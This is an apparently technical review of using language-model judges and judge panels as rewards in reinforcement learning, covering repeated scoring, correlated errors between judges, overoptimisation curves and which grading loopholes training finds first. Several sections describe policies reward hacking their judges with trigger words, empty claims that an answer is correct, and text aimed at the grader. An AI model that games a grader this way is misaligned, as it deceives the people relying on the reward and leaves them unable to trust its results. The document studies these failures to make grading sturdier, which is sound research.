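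The second model added 1.8 points at 32 votes, more than voting had added over the single call without randomness. It was a reward model trained to predict whether a critique led to the right verdict, so it contributed information that more votes from the same judge don't provide. It also needs an extra forward pass for every vote.

Other judges gained less. An ordinary judge built on the same base model rose from 67.0 to 67.6 with eight votes. A model that wrote a critique and then output a number gained 0.3 points, because its scores barely changed even when its critiques did. Liu, Wang and colleagues left the use of DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work, so these results apply only to fixed answers.

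### Gains and prices on RewardBench 2

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) measured repeated scoring on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, a test of judges. Each prompt comes with one good answer and three worse ones. The judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10, and it succeeds only if the good answer gets the highest average score outright. The table shows results for three OpenAI judges, with costs relative to one GPT-5.4 call per answer.

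| Judge | One call | Average of 8 | Cost of 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 5.0× |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 1.2× |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | 0.4× |

Eight GPT-5.4 calls cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for reading the prompt once. Each extra call therefore adds about 57% of the price of the first. Three calls gave roughly 70% of the gain from eight, or about 3.4 percentage points for each of the first two extra calls and 0.6 for each of the next five.

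The smaller judges gained the most, and eight calls to the mini model beat one call to the full model but cost 20% more. Adding one sentence about what matters in that kind of task to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's single-call accuracy by 3.0 points, nearly as much as an extra call, at almost no cost.

Much of the improvement came from breaking ties, which counted as failures. GPT-5.4's tie rate fell from 20.4% with one call to 4.5% with eight. If every tie had been between the good answer and one other, breaking ties at random would have raised the score to about 82% with one call and 84% with eight. The improvement in judgment could therefore be much smaller than 10 points.

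Ties do matter in training, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore evaluates judges by how often two rollouts in a group receive the same reward and how often all of them do. A developer can break many ties with a single call by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as some of the non-reasoning judges described earlier do.

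Even at temperature zero, averaging eight calls raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%. Lail and Markham suspect that GPU rounding makes the calls differ. They turned off the models' extended reasoning. Such reasoning may reduce variation, so a judge that uses it could gain less from repeated calls.

### How many calls settle a verdict

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed an average of 11 calls to match the judge's 50-call verdict with 95% probability. That is many calls per rollout, and the 50-call verdict may itself be wrong.

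*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) measured how many verdicts a judge needs to identify which of two AI systems people prefer, based on human votes for 23 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts for 22 of the pairs, while human voters often needed more. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to identify the preferred system for 8 pairs, and GPT-6 Luna for 16, at every sample size tested. The judges compared systems rather than grading one answer repeatedly, but in both cases more verdicts from a biased judge don't correct the bias.

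In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) similarly found from four datasets of judgments that repeated samples added little when their errors were correlated, as they are when a judge misreads an answer the same way each time.

The judge's instructions are another source of consistent error, and rerunning the judge with them unchanged can't show how much the verdict depends on their wording. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 28.2 percentage points higher than between identical reruns.

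### What steadier grades buy in training

For pass-or-fail grades, theory links the benefit to a single number:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

J is the difference between the expected reward of a correct output and that of a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, analyzes when grading noise only slows learning and when it reverses learning. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the theory, random errors slow learning to a speed proportional to J, stop it when J is zero and reverse it when J is negative.

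If a judge errs at random on 20% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.6, and a majority vote of nine raises it to 0.96. But if the judge accepts 60% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones, the same vote lowers J from 0.30 to 0.27. Model judges tend to err by accepting wrong outputs, so a developer should check the false-positive rate before using a majority vote.

#### Random errors

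In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for a random share of questions. With 40% of questions reversed, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak of 75.9% with accurate rewards. With 50% reversed, where J is zero, training failed.

This result probably overstates how well training tolerates noise. In the same study, rewarding phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking any answers brought the model's score to 70.2%. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which random rewards raised a related Qwen model's score by 21.4 points on the same test. Much of the improvement may come from bringing out skills the model learned in pretraining, and doing so takes little accurate feedback.

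In a cleaner test using newly generated arithmetic problems, Egashira and colleagues found that randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered a small Qwen model's final accuracy from 85.6% to 82.2%, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's from 93.5% to 87.4%.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that how errors are spread over a group also matters. They trained Qwen3 8B on programming problems and reversed 10% of the test results in different patterns. The final score was 0.884 with accurate rewards, 0.883 when an error reversed the results for a whole group of rollouts, and 0.863 when each rollout's results were reversed separately.

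If all the rewards in a group are reversed, every advantage in that group changes sign, but the average update still points in the right direction as long as most groups are graded correctly. Errors made separately on each rollout scramble the order within a group. A judge's variation between calls causes separate errors, because each rollout gets its own call. Extra calls can therefore recover more than the MATH-500 result suggests, although the evidence on separate errors comes from only two runs with this model.

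Random errors do more harm in some other conditions, which Gupta and Joshi collect:

- **Weak policies.** Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, a level that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated.
- **A fixed training budget.** Slower learning then means a worse final policy.
- **A KL penalty.** The policy can settle at a level that depends on J, so longer training may not make up the difference.
- **Missing safeguards.** In runs with a KL penalty and no limit on the size of each update, random errors cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test.
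- **More false positives.** At the same J of 0.3, a policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. It scored 20.8 with accurate grades.

A more accurate grader may improve the policy very little. Lv and colleagues trained policies against three reward models that picked the better answer 65%, 75% and 85% of the time. GPT-4o then compared the policies' answers to 200 prompts. The policy from the 85% model had a net lead of only 4 percentage points over the one from the 75% model, while the policy from the 65% model was clearly worse. Eight calls to GPT-5.4 also added about ten points of accuracy, but the value of such a gain probably depends on how accurate the judge already was.

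#### Errors the policy can trigger

Errors that the policy can cause do far more damage than random ones. The "python" trigger described earlier cut the Qwen model's accuracy to 0.6%, while accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points.

Egashira and colleagues also tested an unreliable version of this trigger. When "python" earned the false reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen run started to collapse, recovered after about step 100 and ended below its normal level. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost normally. A plausible reason is that a correct answer always earned the reward, so using the trigger became the worse option as the policy's arithmetic improved.

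Variation between calls can therefore protect training, and voting can remove that protection. A majority vote over nine calls would turn a trigger that works 80% of the time into one that works 98% of the time, close to the setting that destroyed the policy. A trigger that works 30% of the time would drop to 10%. These predictions come from arithmetic, as Egashira and colleagues did not test voting.

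### Extra calls or extra rollouts

The main alternative is to use the compute to generate more rollouts. *DUET* (2026), a method for dividing a token budget among prompts, relies on the standard result that the variance of a policy update falls as 1/n with n independent rollouts per prompt. More rollouts average out both the judge's variation and the differences between rollouts. Extra judge calls reduce only the judge's variation, but they can take much less compute.

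Let V be the variance in expected reward between rollouts, and U the variance between calls on the same rollout. Let C be the compute for generating a rollout, training on it and having the judge read it, and c the compute for writing one verdict. For a fixed budget, the noise in the update is proportional to

$$\left(V + \frac{U}{k}\right)(C + kc)$$

which is lowest when

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{U}{V}}$$

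The next table applies this to a judge that is the same size as the policy and writes half as many tokens as the rollout contains. Half the rollouts are correct. The judge is equally likely to pass an incorrect rollout as to fail a correct one, and its errors are random and independent across calls. The savings are relative to one call per rollout at the same level of noise.

| Error rate per call | Best k with caching | Compute saved | Best k without caching | Compute saved |
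|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 1% | 1 | 0% |
| 10% | 2 | 11% | 1 | 0% |
| 20% | 4 | 34% | 2 | 13% |
| 30% | 7 | 57% | 4 | 33% |

Calling a fairly unreliable judge two to four times is worthwhile if the server caches the rollout. If the judge rarely changes its verdict, the compute is better used for more rollouts. Too many calls can also reduce the savings. At a 20% error rate, sixteen calls save only 5% compared with one.

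Extra judge calls add relatively little compute to a long rollout if the server can cache the rollout. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens and the judge writes a 1,000-token verdict, going from one call to eight adds about 1.4% to the compute of the run. Without caching, the judge rereads the rollout on each call, and a run with eight calls takes 2.4 times as much compute as a run with one.

This formula leaves out other benefits of more rollouts, such as a better chance of finding a rare good solution. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts with 7-billion-parameter models. The models learned most from a given number of prompts with groups of 32, but smaller groups were better on a small compute budget because each prompt used less compute.

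Before choosing, a developer can have the judge grade a few hundred rollouts ten times each. The variation between grades of the same rollout gives an estimate of U, and comparing the average grades with a reference judge's reveals some of the consistent bias. If most of the error is bias, extra calls and extra rollouts won't remove it, and the compute is better used on a judge that makes different mistakes.

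## Panels of different judges and their shared errors

A panel grades each rollout with several different judges and combines their verdicts into one reward. Repeated calls to one judge can't remove a bias it has on every call, but a judge from another company may not have that bias. A panel takes more compute than the same number of calls to one judge of similar size, because each judge has to process the whole rollout itself, while repeated calls to one judge can reuse that processing.

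### Average, majority or unanimity

If two of three judges pass a rollout, averaging their verdicts gives a reward of 0.67, a majority vote gives 1, and a unanimity rule, which requires every judge to pass it, gives 0.

To see which errors each rule makes, suppose each of the three judges accepts 90% of correct rollouts and 30% of wrong ones, independently of the others. All three accept a correct rollout with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and a wrong one with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The voting formula from the previous section gives the corresponding probabilities for a majority vote.

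The last column of the table assumes that the judges share some errors. Each judge still accepts 30% of wrong rollouts, but all three accept the same one in eight, and each independently accepts 20% of the rest.

| Rule | Reward for a correct rollout | Reward for a wrong one, independent errors | Reward for a wrong one, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average of three | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
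| Majority of three | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

When the judges' errors are independent, requiring unanimity removes over 90% of false positives but rejects 27% of correct rollouts, up from 10%. A majority vote reduces both kinds of error, though it removes far fewer false positives. As before, averaging only makes the rewards steadier. With the shared error, unanimity accepts almost five times as many wrong rollouts as it does with independent errors, and adding more judges with the same blind spot could not bring its false positive rate below 12.5%.

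Unanimity also works with repeated calls to one model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes ZeroGUI, which queries a judge several times about screenshots of an agent's work and requires all the answers to agree, which greatly reduces false positives.

Developers can also choose a threshold between majority and unanimity. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When any four judges could veto an item, the panel rejected more of it, but still only 30.9%, and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

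A veto would do more harm on a panel that errs towards rejection. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven judges checked programs, about 80% of which were correct. The most lenient judge rejected 10.5% of the programs and the strictest 52.6%, so requiring unanimity would have rejected at least two fifths of the correct ones. Judges with similar accuracy can also differ in which way they err. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten models that checked exam answers against an answer key. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, but switching models could change the share of errors that were false positives by 56 percentage points. A developer therefore has to test the judges on labeled rollouts before choosing a voting rule.

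### The effective number of judges

The benefit of averaging depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose J judges score a rollout, each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. The variance of the average error combines J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

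$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{J\cdot\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\cdot\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}$$

The average of n independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the effective number of judges:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

As J grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is worth less than two independent judges, and at 0.1 the limit is ten.

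In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

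The next table shows how much each added judge helps at that correlation. The last column uses the earlier operation counts for judges that are as large as the policy and write half as many tokens as the rollout contains.

| Judges | Effective judges | Error variance, compared with one judge | Total compute compared with free grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.38× |
| 2 | 1.44 | 70% | 1.75× |
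| 3 | 1.68 | 59% | 2.13× |
| 5 | 1.95 | 51% | 2.88× |
| 9 | 2.18 | 46% | 4.38× |
| No limit | 2.56 | 39% | No limit |

Grading compute rises in proportion to the number of judges, but the benefit soon levels off. The second judge adds 0.44 effective judges, while the ninth adds 0.04. Going from five judges to nine increases the whole run's compute by about 50% and reduces the error variance by only 5% of a single judge's variance.

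All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Not all of these were clear mistakes, since 36 of the pairs came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and for 22 no label had the support of half the annotators. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

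The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers, the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. It was 92.7% accurate, compared with 95.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. Developers need labeled data both to identify the best judge and to measure the correlation between judges' errors. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of judges stabilized after about 200 to 300 labeled items.

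More elaborate ways of counting the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using a statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes. These closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on another dataset. Removing a judge sometimes worked better. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy on the sentence pairs by 1.3 points.

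### Why agreement is not proof

Kohli's nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 9.1% of these labels were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take illegitimate shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, provides a smaller example. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether each agent had cheated, and people labeled 31 runs, most of them difficult. When the two judges agreed, their verdict matched the human label in 18 of 23 cases (78%), compared with 19 of 25 (76%) for each judge alone.

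Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores alone are not enough to detect an error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges all give answer A a score of 8 and answer B a score of 6. A may be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and all five judges may overrate A by two points because it sounds confident. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based only on them can determine which is true.

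Disagreement between judges measures a different part of the error. Suppose each judge's error is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all the judges and uⱼ is that judge's own independent error. Then

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. The shared error c doesn't appear in the second expression. Take a panel of five with a shared variance of 4 and an individual variance of 1. Its average has an error variance of 4.2 and its expected disagreement is 0.8. If the shared variance is 0.25 and the individual variance is 4, the error variance falls to 1.05 and the disagreement rises to 3.2. The second panel disagrees four times as much as the first but has a quarter of the error. This is why the disagreement penalties described earlier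 miss exploits that every member overrates.

Finding a shared error requires an outside check, such as human labels or a program that compares answers with the correct one. A stronger judge can serve as the check, but its own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel, because the comparison subtracts the same wrong number from every panel member's score. Afrin and Shihab show that two checks with unrelated errors avoid this problem, but such checks are hard to find for open-ended work. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out graders from different model families, the graders' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

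#### An audit of every possible panel

Afrin and Shihab also tested all 31 panels they could form from five judges. A model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of several hundred school math problems, and each panel chose the answer it scored highest. A program then checked the chosen answers on 120 test problems.

The five-judge panel chose a correct answer slightly more often than single judges did on average, an improvement of 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). Its proxy reward also overstated the quality of the chosen answer by 0.107 less on the audit's calibrated scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139).

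No rule for combining the judges' scores clearly beat the plain average, which selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Taking the minimum score, penalizing disagreement, and weighting the judges based on their error correlations each reached 10.8%, one more problem out of 120. A single judge chosen on separate data reached 7.5%.

The audit was small and its task was unusual. Only 3% of the model's answers were correct, and over 60% of the test problems had no correct answer among the 32 answers sampled. The audit also selected from fixed answers, so it doesn't show what happens when a policy trains against the panel.

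### Training runs with a panel as the reward

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with a strict panel as the reward. Judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all had to accept an answer, and none saw the correct answer. Zhou used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

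Before training, the panel accepted 41% of the policy's wrong answers. Two rounds of training raised this to 73% without improving the policy's accuracy. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that played no part in the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%. The policy had therefore learned to write wrong answers that convinced judges in general.

A panel of three judges did little better than a single judge on answers from a policy trained against one judge. In one run, the panel unanimously accepted 55% of that policy's wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected if the judges' errors were independent. The strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two lowered the rate by less than two percentage points.

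Zhou's explanation is that the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If a more plausible wrong answer is more likely to pass each judge, it's also more likely to pass a majority vote, a unanimity rule or any other rule where an extra vote to accept never hurts the answer. Raising the threshold means a wrong answer has to look more plausible to pass, but training can keep making answers look more plausible.

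These runs favored exploitation because Zhou prevented the policy from reasoning before it answered, which kept its accuracy low and gave it many wrong answers to make convincing. In a run against a single judge where the policy could reason, its accuracy started at 84%, and after training the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the policy's accuracy by only 9 percentage points.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, averaged across judges instead of requiring them to be unanimous. They trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with a variant of GRPO. The reward was based on how likely each judge was to answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the policy was its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but it collapsed when training continued much longer. The policy had learned to repeat its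 answer and to add empty phrases claiming the answer had to be correct.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the policy's verdict with those of three fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Going back to the single judge and giving it the correct answers to some questions worked much better. With answers to just 1% of the questions, the collapse largely disappeared, and with 10%, accuracy remained stable. Adding known answers to the prompt takes almost no compute, while the panel used four judges for every rollout.

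Both experiments used small judges. A panel of frontier models might resist exploitation for longer, but it would cost far more to run. Mahmoud and colleagues used three frontier models only as a reference on a few hundred test prompts, and they describe even that as expensive because every criterion needs three calls.

### What makes judges err differently

Under the formula, lowering the correlation helps more than enlarging the panel. Halving Kohli's correlation to about 0.20 would make nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, which is more than a panel of any size could reach at the original correlation.

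Choosing judges from different companies helps a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the second leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second, after adjusting for other features such as accuracy.

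Kohli found a similarly small difference, with error correlations averaging about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found that judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. This is a reason to leave the policy's own family off the panel.

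More accurate models share more errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. Kohli saw this when taking only the best judge from each family. These seven judges were equivalent to 1.93 independent ones, fewer than the 2.09 that the formula gives for seven judges with the full panel's average correlation. A developer may therefore have to choose between accurate judges and independent ones. Errors may be even more correlated among models stronger than those Kohli tested, but no measurement here covers them.

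In the Google experiments described earlier, pretraining reward models separately made them more diverse. The evidence that training data affects the errors judges share is less direct. Kim and colleagues found that a shared base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 points on the first leaderboard. Models with the same base often share training data as well, so this figure doesn't separate the effect of data from that of architecture.

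Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature, but the nine judges remained equivalent to between 2.15 and 2.18 independent judges. Asking them to reason first increased the correlation to 0.456 and reduced the effective number to 1.94. Some of the training runs in earlier sections suggest that extra reasoning can make each judge harder to exploit, but it doesn't necessarily make judges more independent.

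A panel may still remove errors caused by the wording of the instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded safety policies without changing their meaning and recorded which verdicts changed. In every pair of the four judges, both judges changed their verdicts on fewer than a fifth of the items where at least one did. If such changes are independent, a majority vote would usually correct them. The paper leaves testing this to future work.

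#### Tools

Running a program gives a judge evidence that reading it does not. Shu tested this by replacing one of the seven code judges with a vote based on test results. Each program was run on 20% of its problem's tests, and the vote was to accept if the program passed them all.

The effective number fell only slightly, from 2.61 to 2.57, but the panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. One new vote can change a majority of seven only when the original vote was 4 to 3, which happened for 16% of the programs. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points on those programs and stayed the same on the others. An average correlation across all rollouts can therefore miss a benefit that is concentrated in close votes.

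The test result was still more accurate without the panel, at 87.6%, and the best single judge reached 87.2%. Running the tests took 49 milliseconds, while a judge call took 5.7 seconds, more than a hundred times as long. The accuracy figures favor the tests, because Shu defined a correct program as one that passes the full set. Any such program also passes a subset, so the subset never rejected a correct program, though independently written tests could.

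#### An answer before the verdict

Zhou obtained the largest improvement by requiring the judge, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Without this requirement, it accepted 72%, even when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself. It could solve 93% of the problems alone, so it had the necessary ability but had been following the solution it was shown.

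The method also prevented exploitation as a reward in three short training runs, using a version where the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy hardly changed. The judge's solution doesn't depend on the rollout, so a developer could use one solution to grade a whole group of rollouts.

This approach requires a judge that can solve the task. In a programming experiment, Zhou had each judge choose the best of 16 programs and measured how far its acceptance rate exceeded the share that passed the tests. When the judges wrote their own solutions first, this gap fell from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but rose from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong. The mathematics version also works only where a program can compare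 final answers.

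## How much more robustness longer and larger training runs need

A grader that resists exploitation for 300 training steps may fail by step 3,000, because a longer run gives the policy more chances to find a grading mistake and more time to learn to exploit it. How much the grader must improve depends on the kind of mistake. If its errors are random across candidates, the harm grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A loophole that the policy can use repeatedly yields reward in proportion to the number of rollouts, so the grader must be much more robust.

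### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how exploitation grows with optimisation pressure. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the reference judge and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one.

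They measured pressure by the KL divergence, which is how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n selection it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the reference score R followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α measures how quickly the policy improves at first, and β measures how strongly exploitation reduces the improvement as the policy moves away from its starting point. The slope is zero at the peak, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Past the peak, further optimisation makes the policy worse.

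Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α in reinforcement learning hardly changed with size, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the peak. β fell roughly logarithmically with size, which means that each equal reduction in β required multiplying the reward model's size by about the same factor.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with 60,000. That 60-fold increase in candidates raised d only from about 2.4 to 3.2. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly doubled d. Values of d from the two methods are not interchangeable, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same gain in proxy reward.

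A reward model also needs more training data to withstand more optimization pressure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, whichever is smaller. For best-of-n, the number of comparisons must therefore grow at least in proportion to n to keep the data from limiting the gain. The procedure they used to show that the limit is attainable needs the number of comparisons to grow with n².

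Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reference judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fit well, though a plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest reward models. Under either curve, returns diminish quickly. In a separate test by Gao and colleagues, training for four passes over the same comparisons brought no gain, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

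### Choosing the best of many candidates

The curves describe single reward models. Afrin and Shihab derived a bound for panels that connects the size of the search to the number of judges. Suppose the policy writes K candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest average score. Let zᵢ be the error in candidate i's average score, with variance v. For any positive number λ,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i z_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda \max_i z_i}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda z_i}\right] \;\le\; K e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$$

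The second step holds because the largest of K positive numbers can't exceed their sum. The third assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i z_i] \le \frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

and the best choice of λ turns the right-hand side into √(2v ln K). The chosen candidate's error can't exceed the largest error, so this is also the most by which the panel can overstate its quality on average.

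With an effective number of judges J_eff, as the previous section defined it, v equals σ²/J_eff, and the bound becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{J_{\text{eff}}}}$$

To hold the bound constant, J_eff must grow in proportion to ln K. Going from 16 candidates to 256 requires twice as many effective judges, and going to a million requires five times as many. That would be a modest requirement if judges made independent errors. The table starts from one judge and 16 candidates and shows how many candidates a larger panel can grade with the same bound. The last column uses Kohli's measured correlation of 0.391.

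| Judges | Candidates, independent errors | Candidates, correlation 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 256 | 54 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 106 |
| 5 | About 1 million | 223 |
| 9 | About 69 billion | 422 |
| No limit | No limit | About 1,200 |

At that correlation, the effective number of judges never exceeds 2.56, so even an unlimited panel can offset a rise from 16 candidates to only about 1,200. This figure is only a rough guide because Kohli's judges chose among labels instead of giving scores. In one of Afrin and Shihab's own audits, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. An unlimited panel would then offset a rise from 16 candidates to only about 150.

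This upper bound can be loose. In simulations with up to eight judges and 32 candidates, the actual overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. The bound assumes that errors average zero over the candidates, apart from an offset shared by every answer to a prompt. If each candidate depends on earlier scores, the errors must still average zero and have no greater spread, given everything observed so far in the search.

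Reinforcement learning tends to break that condition, because each update moves the policy towards outputs that the panel overrates, so Afrin and Shihab do not extend the guarantee to such training. The logarithmic result is therefore a best case for training, and a loophole that the policy learns to repeat needs a different calculation.

### Which loophole training finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can predict the first exploit before training starts. Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved math problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward. The researchers studied 14 patterns that such judges sometimes accept in place of an answer, including stray symbols, bare claims of correctness and text written to look like instructions to the grader.

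The policy produced these patterns unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced about a quarter with the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at all three.

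Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems, and how often each starting policy produced it in 4,000 samples. They multiplied the two rates by the number of responses per step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

N was 256, p is the share of responses that contain the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate on it. A pattern that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3, so the policy initially receives about three false rewards per step from it.

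The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 GRPO steps each. Twenty-four runs tested each of four judges on both hard and easy problems, nine tested three more judges on the hard problems, and three were controls with no planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of accepted wrong outputs had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the first exploited pattern had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither measure.

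Exposure also predicted the timing. Before exploitation began, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 false rewards from the winning pattern. The step at which it began was almost inversely proportional to exposure, and the fitted line comes to roughly

$$t \approx \frac{280}{\text{exposure}}$$

A pattern with an exposure of 3 would take off at about step 90, and one with an exposure of 6 at about step 45.

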